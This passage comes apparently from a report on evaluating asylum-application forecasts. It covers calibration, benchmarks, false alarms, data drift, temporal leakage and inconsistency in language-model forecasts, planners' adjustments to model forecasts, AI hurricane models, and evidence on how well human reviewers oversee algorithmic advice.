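Counting the misses above and below the range separately helps to identify the fault in a forecast. All six of B's misses are above 500. A sound 80 per cent range should leave only one outcome in ten above its upper limit, and six out of twelve would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 tries. Misses only above the range suggest that the whole forecast is too low, while misses on both sides suggest that the range is too narrow.

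Averages across countries can also hide a poor forecast for one country. In Zens and Bijak's hindcast, an average of 90.4 per cent of outcomes fell below the 90th percentile of the one-month forecast, very close to the expected 90 per cent. But in Hungary, 11 per cent of outcomes fell below the 1st percentile, compared with an expected 1 per cent. Zens and Bijak attribute this to political decisions under the Orbán government.

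Coverage also changed with the forecast horizon. In forecasts made six months ahead, 95 per cent of outcomes fell below the predicted 90th percentile, so a planner who provided enough places to meet that percentile would have paid for more empty places than intended.

A forecast range can have good coverage and still be too wide to be useful. A range of 0 to 2,000 for Region B would contain every outcome, but the region could not use it to decide how many beds to prepare.

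### Comparison with a simple benchmark

A model should at least beat a method that costs nothing, such as repeating last month's figure. The usual measure is skill:

skill = 1 − (model's average error ÷ benchmark's average error)

If Region B's monthly figures follow a bell curve around 500 and are independent from month to month, the model's average absolute error is about 108. Using last month's figure as the forecast gives an average absolute error of about 90. The model's skill is therefore 1 − 108/90 = −0.2, so the agency would do better in Region B by using last month's figure. The same calculation gives a skill of about +0.17 for the national total, so someone who saw only the national result would recommend the model.

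When officials plan for the 75th percentile because a missing place costs three times as much as an empty one, analysts can score that figure with the pinball loss:

- if the outcome is above the planned figure, loss = 0.75 × the shortfall;
- if it is below, loss = 0.25 × the excess.

Under quantile loss at the 75th percentile, planning for 400 people when 500 arrive gives a loss of 75, while planning for 600 gives a loss of 25. Zens and Bijak used this type of loss at the 95th percentile, where a shortfall counts 19 times as much as an equal excess. Averaged across countries, the best models reduced the loss by about 25 per cent compared with a benchmark that assumed each country's level drifts at random from its last value. On a measure that covers the whole forecast distribution, the reduction was only about 10 per cent.

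The differences between countries may matter more to an agency than the average. The reduction at the 95th percentile was 62 per cent in France but 2.5 per cent in Finland. An agency in Finland could reasonably prefer the simple method because it is easier to check.

A benchmark cannot reveal an error that it shares with the model, such as one caused by records that understate demand.

### False alarms when there are many groups

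Breaking results down by region raises the chance of a false alarm. If an agency tests 20 regions and accepts a one-in-20 risk of a false alarm in each, it should expect one false alarm on average even when every forecast is unbiased. If the regions' errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted risk by the number of tests. With 20 regions, a region is flagged only if chance alone would produce its result with a probability of at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Region B's probability is about 0.0012, so it is flagged. With 50 regions the limit is 0.001, and B is no longer flagged, though its shortage is the same. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the regions it flags. That suits a first screening, because a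 missed bias leaves people without beds, while a false alarm only takes an analyst an afternoon to check.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can also stop an agency from choosing a system because of a difference that is due to chance. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) set up the language model GPT-4o in eight ways to sort 1,200 questions that MPs had asked the UK prime minister into 21 policy topics. Accuracy, measured against human coders, ranged from 68.2 to 70.3 per cent. After correcting for the 28 pairwise comparisons between set-ups, Yorke found no significant difference in accuracy.

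The same reasoning applies to Zens and Bijak's coverage results, which report seven percentiles for each of 27 countries. Some of these 189 figures will look wrong by chance. In Denmark, 97 per cent of outcomes fell below the 90th percentile. A sound forecast would produce such a result slightly less than one time in 100, so one or two among 189 are unremarkable. Hungary's figure of 11 per cent, where 1 per cent was expected, is far too large to attribute to chance.

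Frequent testing, like testing many groups, produces more false alarms. Napierała and colleagues calculate that if one observation in 100 crosses a threshold by chance, weekly data will give a false alarm about every two years, and hourly data about every four days. Agencies should therefore set thresholds and choose which groups to test before they look at the errors.

### Changed inputs

The tests so far need outcomes. Another approach is to change one input, leave the rest alone and see how far the forecast moves:

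sensitivity = percentage change in forecast ÷ percentage change in input

Suppose analysts raise the number of recent border crossings by 10 per cent. Region A's forecast rises from 1,000 to 1,080, a sensitivity of 0.8, and Region B's from 400 to 404, a sensitivity of 0.1. If applications in B have risen and fallen with border crossings, the model makes too little use of this input there, which could explain why its forecast has stayed at 400. Analysts can also test assumptions this way, for example by changing a protection scheme's end date.

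Irrelevant changes to a request should not change the forecast. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked a language model for probabilities about share prices and added remarks such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." Most of the remarks made its answers to related questions more contradictory, in some cases by a factor of ten. An agency that uses a language model should therefore use standard wording for its request and test variations of it.

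This test shows how a model's forecast depends on its inputs, but it cannot detect an influence that the model leaves out, and a stable forecast can still be wrong.

### Disagreement between models

Analysts can also forecast the same quantity with several models and compare the results. Suppose three models give 980, 1,000 and 1,030 for Region A, and 400, 410 and 520 for Region B. The gap between the highest and lowest forecasts is 5 per cent of the average in A and 27 per cent in B. Averaging B's three figures would give 443 and hide the disagreement, so it is better to ask why the third model differs. It may, for example, use only the past two years of data, in which case the disagreement suggests that conditions in B have changed.

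Models with the same data or design tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent models. On 191 questions in Yorke's experiment, all eight versions of one model gave the same answer and the human coders had chosen a different one, though the coders may have been wrong in some of these cases.

Leaving out the disputed cases is also misleading. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, the accuracy of the default set-up rose from 69.6 to 79.0 per cent, although none of its answers changed. A hindcast that omits the months on which models disagreed would look better for the same reason, and those may be the months when planners most need an accurate forecast.

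### Drift in the incoming data

A model may go wrong because the data it receives no longer resemble the data it learned from. One common measure, the population stability index, compares the share of cases in each category then and now:

index = sum over categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose 20 per cent of Region B's applicants in the training data had applied before, and the share is now 40 per cent. The population stability index is 0.2 × ln(2) − 0.2 × ln(0.75), or about 0.20. By a rule of thumb from credit scoring, a value of 0.1 should be investigated and 0.25 is a major shift. The change matters because repeat applicants are already in the country and may not need a new reception place.

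Drift in the data often comes from the office that records them. Napierała and colleagues found that asylum applications in Italy dropped in weeks with more than one public holiday and rose by almost the same amount the week after, as staff caught up. Greece's asylum service grew from 290 staff at the end of 2015 to 650 a year later. Monthly applications rose from about 4,000 in the first half of 2016 to 8,000 in November, but part of that rise may reflect the extra staff. In June 2016 Greece began pre-registering people on the mainland, and in the first month it found 15,500 who had not yet been able to apply. Analysts can rule out many false alarms by comparing the data with staffing records and a calendar.

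Checking inputs for drift gives an early warning because it doesn't require outcome data. But it can miss a change in how inputs relate to outcomes if the inputs themselves stay the same. For example, if a neighbouring country closes its border, the same number of crossings may lead to more applications in Region B.

### Language models that already know the outcome

Hindcasts are much less trustworthy for language models than for ordinary statistical models, which use only the data that analysts give them. A language model is trained on a large part of the internet, up to a date called its training cutoff. If analysts ask it in 2026 to forecast asylum applications for 2022 "as of January 2022", its answer may reflect the later invasion of Ukraine.

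Restricting the test to events after the model's cutoff helps, but stated cutoffs are unreliable. Paleka, Goel and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly dated a mid-November meeting between presidents Biden and Xi. They concede that it could have guessed, because newspapers were already discussing a visit. They suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release.

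A search tool can also reveal information from after the forecast date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous later. The choice of questions can give answers away too. If a test in 2025 includes a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, the answer must be no, because a yes could not have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have reached that age.

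Partial knowledge of an outcome does more damage than one might expect. Suppose an honest forecast for Region B is 400, the outcome is 500, and a leak moves the forecast halfway, to 450. The error halves, but the squared error falls from 10,000 to 2,500, so half a leak brings three-quarters of the benefit of knowing the answer. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, derive the general rule for forecasts of yes-or-no events:

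improvement in score = squared error of the honest forecast × w(2 − w)

Here w is how far the leak moves the forecast towards the outcome, from 0 to 1. The leak improves the forecast most when the error without it would have been large, as it is for surprises. Zhang and Stadie tested this by training two copies of a model on the same documents, with the outcomes removed for one copy. At the highest dose, the copy that had seen the outcomes gained about 13 times as much on the hardest fifth of questions as on the easiest fifth. Hindcasts of sudden surges in arrivals are therefore the least trustworthy.

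A common check compares a model's scores before and after its training cutoff, assuming that a drop reveals memorised answers. Zhang and Stadie prove that this comparison cannot separate leakage from legitimate knowledge. They scored five leading models only on events after their cutoffs, and four still did significantly better on the earlier of these events. This is because a model has more information about the period just before its cutoff, and that information becomes outdated. To measure leakage, analysts need an outside reference, such as a comparable model whose training data cannot include the outcomes. Using such references, they found a clear sign of leakage in one model, GPT-5.5, and no significant leakage in several others, although their tests could have missed small effects.

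The cleanest evidence comes from forecasts an agency records before the outcome is known, though it builds up slowly when forecasts are annual. Leakage also affects ordinary forecasting models that use a language model to prepare their data. If the language model rates the severity of a conflict from old news reports, its knowledge of later events may influence the rating.

### Answers that contradict each other

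Language models can also give probabilities that don't add up, and analysts can test for this without waiting for outcomes. Suppose an agency asks a model for the probability that Region B will receive 400 to 499 applications, then 500 to 599, then 400 to 599. The first two answers must add up to the third. In an example about share prices from Andrews and Sarkar, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 for the two parts, which add up to 0.7833, but 0.8167 for the whole.

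*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposes several tests of whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. Rephrasing a question should not change the answer, and a forecast of how many people will have climbed Everest by a given year should not be lower for a later year. An agency can apply the same rule to forecasts of the cumulative number of applications. It can also check that regional forecasts add up to the national one if all of them are averages, since medians and upper limits need not add up.

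How often a model's answers contradict each other depends on how people ask the questions. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, put related questions to three models in separate chats, and for almost every combination of model and consistency rule, the answers broke the rule in more than half the scenarios. When they asked the questions in one conversation, the failures fell to 10 per cent for one model and to a single scenario out of 30 for another. Andrews and Sarkar compared 15 models, including some from 2026, and found contradictions in all of them, though the worst model's were about 100 times as large as the best one's. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent consistency for most models on two measures, both of which compare possible outcomes of the same event. In the model that Andrews and Sarkar studied most closely, asking all 14 related questions together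 almost eliminated the contradictions. It is therefore better to ask related questions together than to let each regional office query the model separately.

Consistency is also some guide to accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compared results on ten consistency checks with later accuracy. Some checks, such as those on conditional probabilities, had a correlation above 0.9 with accuracy, while others had little correlation. But adjusting a model's answers to make them consistent did not make its forecasts more accurate. The forecasts for Regions A and B are consistent, since 1,000 and 400 add up to 1,400, but the forecast for B is still 20 per cent too low.

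### Which outputs reach a reviewer

When people cannot read every output, a system can send only the doubtful ones to a reviewer. Yorke tested such a rule on the eight set-ups of GPT-4o. The rule flagged any answer whose confidence score, taken from the model's own probabilities, was below 0.99. Although the set-ups were almost equally accurate, the share of answers flagged ranged from 0.9 to 41.0 per cent.

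With the default set-up, the rule flagged 36.0 per cent of answers, and the rest were 83.6 per cent accurate, compared with 69.6 per cent overall, so the flagged answers were more likely to be wrong. When Yorke asked the model to reason step by step first, the rule flagged 0.9 per cent, and the rest were hardly more accurate than the whole set (68.7 against 68.5 per cent). Most of the errors would have gone through without review. This may be partly technical, because the procedure could read the score before the model had reached its final answer. The experiment also involved sorting text rather than forecasting, and had no real reviewers. Still, Yorke shows that a change that barely affects accuracy can remove almost all the flags a reviewer would rely on.

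The same can happen with forecasts. Suppose an agency sends forecasts with wide ranges to a reviewer. Region A's range spans 380 people, or 38 per cent of its forecast, and Region B's spans 200 people, or 50 per cent. If the agency flags ranges wider than 300 people, the reviewer gets Region A's forecast, which has nothing wrong with it. If it flags ranges wider than 45 per cent of the forecast, the reviewer gets Region B's. An agency can test its rule on past forecasts by checking whether those the rule would have let through were more accurate than those it would have flagged.

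## What happens when people adjust model forecasts

A reviewer who doubts a forecast can hold it back, add a warning or change the number. Analysts can easily test the effect of a change by later comparing the original and adjusted forecasts with the outcome. Most of the evidence comes from companies, which forecast sales of thousands of products and learn the results within weeks.

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts from a retailer and three manufacturers. Software produced an initial forecast from past sales, and planners could change it if they expected something unusual, such as a promotion. The changes improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Large changes tended to help more than small ones, which often made forecasts less accurate. Lowering a forecast was much more likely to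 improve it than raising it.

### Forecast value added

Forecasters call the improvement from an adjustment forecast value added:

forecast value added = model's error − adjusted forecast's error

Both errors ignore the direction of the miss, so a positive result means that the adjustment helped. If the model forecasts 400 asylum applications for Region B and 500 people apply, its error is 100, and four possible adjustments would score as follows:

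| Adjusted forecast | Error | Forecast value added |
|---|---|---|
| 380 | 120 | −20 |
| 480 | 20 | +80 |
| 580 | 80 | +20 |
| 650 | 150 | −50 |

An adjustment improves a forecast if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the size of the error. A more accurate model's forecasts are therefore harder to improve by hand, because fewer adjustments are small enough to help. Region B's forecast was 100 too low, so any increase of less than 200 would have improved it. If the model forecasts 1,000 applicants for Region A and 1,010 people apply, only an increase of less than 20 would help.

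One month's result may be luck, so an agency needs the average over many adjustments. It can also calculate the value added at each stage, which Doherty (2024) describes as a way to evaluate each department's input. If a regional office raises B's forecast from 400 to 480 and the finance department then cuts it to 430, the first change reduces the error by 80 and the second increases it by 50. The final figure is still better than the model's, so comparing only those two would hide the finance department's mistake.

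### Raising and lowering a forecast

A working paper on the same four companies, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues' *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives the errors before and after adjustment. These are the percentage errors for the three manufacturers, with the most extreme values removed from the means:

| Planners' change | Forecasts | Median error, model | Median error, adjusted | Mean error, model | Mean error, adjusted |
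|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | 4,013 | 20.2 | 17.6 | 29.1 | 39.6 |
| Lowered | 3,392 | 20.7 | 15.7 | 46.9 | 26.6 |

When planners raised forecasts, the median error fell but the mean rose, because some of the increases produced very large errors. The planners were often right that the model's figure was too low, but they raised it too far. At the median, these forecasts were 9.8 per cent too low before the adjustment and 9.4 per cent too high after it, so about half the increase would have been enough.

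The means probably exaggerate the difference between raising and lowering forecasts, because percentage error favours low forecasts, as Gneiting's simulation showed. But planners also adjusted in the wrong direction more often when they raised a forecast (34 per cent of the time) than when they lowered it (28 per cent), and these percentages do not depend on the error measure.

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, blame poor upward adjustments on optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage. They report that adjustments cut the manufacturers' average percentage error by 3.6 points, and that banning upward adjustments would have increased this gain to more than 20 points. The second figure appears to cover only the forecasts that planners lowered. Averaged over all the forecasts they adjusted, the gain would have been about 9 points, still more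 than twice the original 3.6. A public body should check how its own adjustments have performed before copying the ban, since its staff may have reasons to prefer a low figure.

Large adjustments went in the right direction more often than small ones. Among the manufacturers' increases, 74 per cent of the larger half were in the right direction, compared with 55 per cent of the smaller half. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners usually need good information before they have the nerve to make a large change that senior managers will notice.

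Many of the small changes had no such basis. Planners changed 75 per cent of forecasts on average, and 91 per cent at the food manufacturer. The pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time. People readily find an explanation for every movement in a graph, including random ones. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings tend to change more of the forecasts they discuss early on, before they tire. In a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor, described in the working paper, people kept making harmful adjustments even though a display showed that the changes were costing them money.

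The retailer's results looked far worse. When its planners raised a forecast, the average percentage error rose from 32 to 65 per cent. Fildes and Goodwin found that these planners were often estimating how much stock would make running out unlikely, so what they called a forecast included a safety margin.

Telling people to leave the margin out may not be enough. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) reports an experiment with 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters. Participants were more inclined to forecast too high during promotions when the company had a high target for keeping goods in stock. Earlier experiments had found that such targets influenced forecasts even when people were clearly told to give the most likely figure and rewarded for accuracy. Staff at a reception agency with a duty never to run out of beds could also be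 inclined to forecast too high.

### Later studies

Planners have done no better when adjusting AI forecasts. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, studied 30 million forecasts that an AI system made for a large European retailer in 2019. Planners often made large increases, and many of these were inaccurate. Their large reductions were rarer but generally more accurate. On average, the planners did not improve the forecasts. A case study of 703 adjustments, *Effect Of Override Size On Forecast Value Add*, found a similar pattern and linked the harmful increases to pressure to meet financial goals.

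*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) provides the broadest evidence, combining about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. There was little evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the model lacked, although this is the usual reason for letting them intervene. Instead, they seemed to respond to irrelevant or less informative cues.

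More information can make an adjustment worse. In two experiments in *Information use in supply chain forecasting*, forecasters knew the average effect of promotions on sales, but the other facts and opinions they received distracted them from it. Similarly, a vivid report from one border crossing could distract an official from what they know about how past closures affected applications.

The stage at which people intervene may matter too. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, staff at a car parts retailer could override the decisions of a data-driven tool, and their overrides cut profit by 5.77 per cent. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let staff at a spare parts chain change the forecasts that went into a stock algorithm, and profit rose by 4.92 per cent compared with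 full automation. Perhaps staff knew something about demand but were worse than the algorithm at setting stock levels, though the experiments may also have differed in other ways. If this explanation is right, a public body could let a caseworker correct the expected number of applicants but not the number of beds calculated from it.

The first experiment also found that overrides increased profit for products whose sales were still growing. Such products usually have a short history, so a model has less data to learn from, as it would for a new protection scheme.

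In a retail field experiment, Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023), in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, found that people added most to machine-learning forecasts when the horizon was long and uncertainty was low, and least when the horizon was short and uncertainty was high. One explanation is that a model has fresh data for a short-term forecast, while people see false patterns in noisy data. An annual asylum forecast has a long horizon and high uncertainty, so neither result applies directly.

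### When people abandon a model

Some people stop using a model altogether after it makes a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) call this algorithm aversion. In their five studies, people lost confidence in a model faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. They avoided the model even when they had seen it do better than the human.

People also give a model less credit for success than they give a person. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people identical sequences of results, attributed to an AI model, a person or a random device. A good record raised people's expectations most when they thought a human forecaster had achieved it. A ministry might therefore drop a model after one bad year and return to an expert whose forecasts have larger errors.

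People do not distrust algorithms in every setting. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which members of the public followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Dietvorst and colleagues found an aversion to algorithms, but it was strongest after people had watched the algorithm perform, so the two findings are compatible. Officials may also trust a machine too much and follow it despite contrary evidence, which is called automation bias.

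*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports three studies in which participants, paid for accuracy, chose between their own forecasts and an imperfect algorithm's. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even when the rules severely restricted the changes, and they performed better as a result.

This complicates the advice to avoid small adjustments. A small change seldom improves a forecast, but officials who are allowed to make one may be less likely to discard the model. An agency can limit the harm by capping the size of changes. If staff may change Region A's forecast of 1,000 by at most 3 per cent, they can add no more than 30 to its error. But a cap would also block the large, well-informed changes that help most, so an agency could instead allow small changes freely and require evidence for larger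 ones.

### Hurricane forecasts

Weather services have some of the best public records of what forecasters add to models. The US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's position and wind speed every six hours, up to five days ahead. Its *Forecast Verification* (2026) web page lists the errors of individual Atlantic forecasts back to 1970. Before writing the official forecast, the center's forecasters consult many models, as well as consensus forecasts that combine several of them.

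Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in 2025. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average error in their forecasts of an Atlantic storm's position that season grew from 20 nautical miles at 12 hours to 162 (300 km) at five days. These official forecasts were more accurate than most models and the consensus forecasts, but a Google DeepMind model was slightly more accurate than the official forecasts from 12 to 72 hours. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecasts set accuracy records at 24 to 120 hours, but DeepMind's model was more accurate from 48 hours onwards.

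The gap between DeepMind's model and the official forecasts widened in 2026. Michael Lowry reports in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that by 6 September the model's five-day track errors were up to 30 per cent smaller than the official ones. A reduction of that size would have cut the official five-day error in the 2025 Atlantic season from 162 nautical miles to 113. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its model gains a full day on earlier models on average, so its three-day forecasts are as good as their two-day forecasts.

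The forecasters' value added on storm tracks is therefore negative when measured against DeepMind's model. This comparison is harsh for 2025, because nobody knew beforehand which model would do best that season, and DeepMind's was new and missed the first storms. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) ranks the official forecast second that year, ahead of the consensus method forecasters had relied on most. By 2026 forecasters had a season of evidence in the model's favour and could probably have given it more weight.

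Forecasters did better on wind speed. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the official forecasts beat every model at 12 and 96 hours and were about as good as DeepMind's at the other horizons. They also did well on rapid intensification, when a storm's maximum winds increase by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues score these forecasts with the critical success index:

index = correct predictions ÷ (correct predictions + misses + false alarms)

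The index divides the number of correctly predicted cases by the total of correct predictions, misses and false alarms. A forecaster who predicts ten cases, six of which happen, and misses six others scores 6/(6 + 6 + 4) = 0.375. For storms that intensified rapidly in 2023–2025, the official forecasts scored higher on this index than the models and detected more of the cases. DeepMind's model was available for only part of the last season, so this is mostly a comparison with older models.

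Forecasters can also allow for a model's known faults. Lowry writes that the European weather centre's AI model predicted storms' tracks well in 2025 but vastly underestimated their strength, with results worse than simple climatology. In August 2026 its developers added a correction that cut the error in strength to a third in tests on the 2025 season. The correction covers only the model's single forecast, so forecasters still have to distrust its ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points.

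Forecasters also make the forecast steadier. Models can shift from one run to the next, but forecasters move the official track gradually until they are confident that a shift is real. The center accepts some loss of accuracy in exchange for this steadiness, because a forecast that changes every six hours is a poor basis for an evacuation.

When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the lowest track error overall, but its early forecasts jumped from one run to the next. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought that the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. This is only one storm, and the center's longer comparison of consistency covers older models. Steadier forecasts also may not require a person, since averaging a model's successive runs would reduce the jumps too.

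Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, was hard to forecast because the models disagreed widely. NOAA, the National Hurricane Center's parent agency, reports that the official track forecast issued four days before landfall was off by only 11 nautical miles. Over the whole storm, the official forecasts were more accurate than those of nearly every model, but DeepMind's model did as well or slightly better.

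Few public forecasters get such frequent and rapid feedback. The center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, each predicting a storm's position at up to eight lead times, and could score them within days. If specialists with that much practice can be less accurate than a model on storm tracks, an agency that forecasts once a year should not assume that its experts improve a model's forecast.

### Working with language models

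A language model can also advise the person who makes the forecast. In *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025), some people used an assistant designed to give high-quality forecasting advice. Others used one designed to be overconfident and to ignore base rates (how often similar events happen). A control group used a less advanced model.

Schoenegger and colleagues found that both assistants, including one that was deliberately poor, improved people's accuracy by 24 to 28 per cent compared with the control group. When they took outliers into account, the better assistant's gain was 41 per cent. Since even the poor assistant helped, some of the benefit may have come from discussing the question rather than from the quality of the advice. These figures measure what the assistants added to people's forecasts, but one would also have to score the assistants' own forecasts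 to find out what the people added.

In *Humans vs Large Language Models* (2023), people and chatbots, including ChatGPT-4, adjusted the same sales forecasts. People generally made the largest changes, and smaller changes often went with larger errors. The chatbots are long out of date, but the result for small changes matches the company studies.

Language models can now adjust forecasts too. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that revises a statistical forecast through a restricted set of actions, each of which needs supporting evidence. An agency should calculate the agent's forecast value added, just as it would a planner's, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for a random movement at least as easily as a planner can.

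### When an adjustment is justified

An adjustment is justified when the person has information that the model lacks and past results show that such information has improved forecasts. Migrationsverket's assumption about Sweden's return programme met the first condition, but only the results of similar adjustments can show whether officials estimate such effects well.

Reviewers should also check whether the model already uses the information. If recent border crossings are one of its inputs, an official who raises the forecast because crossings have increased counts the increase twice. A feeling that the figure looks low is not enough reason to change it, but the official can mention the doubt in the briefing.

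An agency's record has to include the model's forecast, the adjusted forecast and the reason for the change. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey, 69 per cent of companies claimed to record their reasons, but none of the four companies that the researchers observed did so effectively. Analysts can use the recorded reasons to examine one kind of adjustment at a time. If eight out of ten adjustments for new laws improved the forecast, that would be encouraging, because adjustments with an even chance of helping would do at least that well only about one time in 18. Analysts should also check the average value added, because two large mistakes can outweigh eight small improvements.

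Officials can have a good reason to adjust a forecast and still adjust it by the wrong amount. Foresight's *When and How Should Statistical Forecasts be Judgmentally Adjusted?* recommends having more than one person estimate the size of the adjustment and breaking the estimate into parts. For a new residence scheme, officials could separately estimate how many people qualify, what share will apply and how many of those applicants would otherwise have claimed asylum. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, reports that breaking estimates down this way improved accuracy in one study, and that feedback on the bias of several recent adjustments may also help.

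Analysts can also correct the adjustments by formula. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found that a procedure for removing bias made adjusted forecasts more accurate. In a simple version, if past increases were typically twice as large as they should have been, analysts would halve the next one. When officials make the same well-founded adjustment year after year, analysts can build it into the model, as the European weather centre did with storm strength.

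## What happens when officials review machine advice

A reviewer can also fail by approving a wrong forecast without checking it. For example, a model might forecast 400 applicants for Region B, and an official might approve that figure unchecked, only for 500 to arrive. One cause is automation bias, or trusting a machine too much. Another is selective adherence, which means following machine advice only when it fits one's prior beliefs. Researchers have studied both mostly with risk scores for individual defendants, families or job applicants.

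### Early experiments

Research on how people respond to machine advice began with automated systems such as those in aircraft cockpits. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) summarises the findings. People, including experts, make two kinds of error. They miss problems because the system gave no alert (omission errors), and they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it (commission errors).

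In a 2019 study, Ben Green and Yiling Chen showed several hundred online workers short profiles of criminal defendants and asked how likely each was to be arrested again or miss a court date if released before trial. Some participants also saw an algorithm's risk score. The score made their predictions more accurate, but they still did worse than the algorithm alone because they tended to depart from it in the wrong cases. They were poor judges of the algorithm's accuracy and of their own. Seeing the score also raised their predictions of risk more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white ones.

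In a 2021 experiment, Green and Chen asked 2,140 members of the public to make decisions instead of predictions. In one part, participants decided whether to grant government loans for home improvements. Some saw a score meant to show how risky each loan was. Seeing it made them more averse to risk, and this shift cut the aid they granted by 8.3 per cent.

These participants were lay people making hypothetical decisions. The evidence Green collects on experienced judges deciding real cases in several US jurisdictions is no more encouraging. Judges frequently detained defendants despite recommendations to release them, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

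### Advice that fits a stereotype

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants assessed teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The researchers counted this as no evidence of automation bias, but participants may still have followed bad advice from both sources.

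The second experiment, with 904 people, varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This selective adherence was about as strong for the human expert's advice as for the algorithm's.

The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate the scandal's effect from other differences between civil servants and the public, or show how long any alertness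 lasts.

### Professionals and a discriminatory system

The largest test of whether reviewers stop discrimination comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier either added up numbers or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

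In a study by Gaudeul and colleagues, a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The rest received advice from a "generic" AI, which used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group in advance that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no visible difference, because professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. They followed neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. The advice still changed who got the jobs and loans. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, those advised by the fair AI showed no such preference, and those advised by the generic AI discriminated against women. The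 generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

An official who often disagrees with a system can still pass on its bias. Suppose a group of professionals would, without advice, choose the woman in 52 of 100 pairs of one man and one woman, and advice that favours men changes six of those choices. The group now chooses the woman 46 times, even though it rejected most of the advice. No single choice looks odd, and counting overrides would not reveal the bias.

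Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals used the AI selectively, following the generic system more often when it matched their preferences. Their results only partly support this, since professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally with either AI or without one. In interviews, 13 of the participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for feedback and guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission team that works on policy design, concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

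### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green read 41 laws and policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, and the others call for human discretion or "meaningful" oversight. All of them let agencies use risky algorithms on the assumption that a person can correct them. Green argues that people mostly can't, so requiring human oversight does little to protect people. The requirement may also do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable.

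In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, but allowed courts to use it in sentencing as long as judges kept their discretion. Green objects that if the score is too unreliable to use without a judge's corrections, and judges tend to correct such scores badly, a judge's involvement does not justify using it. An agency that expects to need many overrides should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

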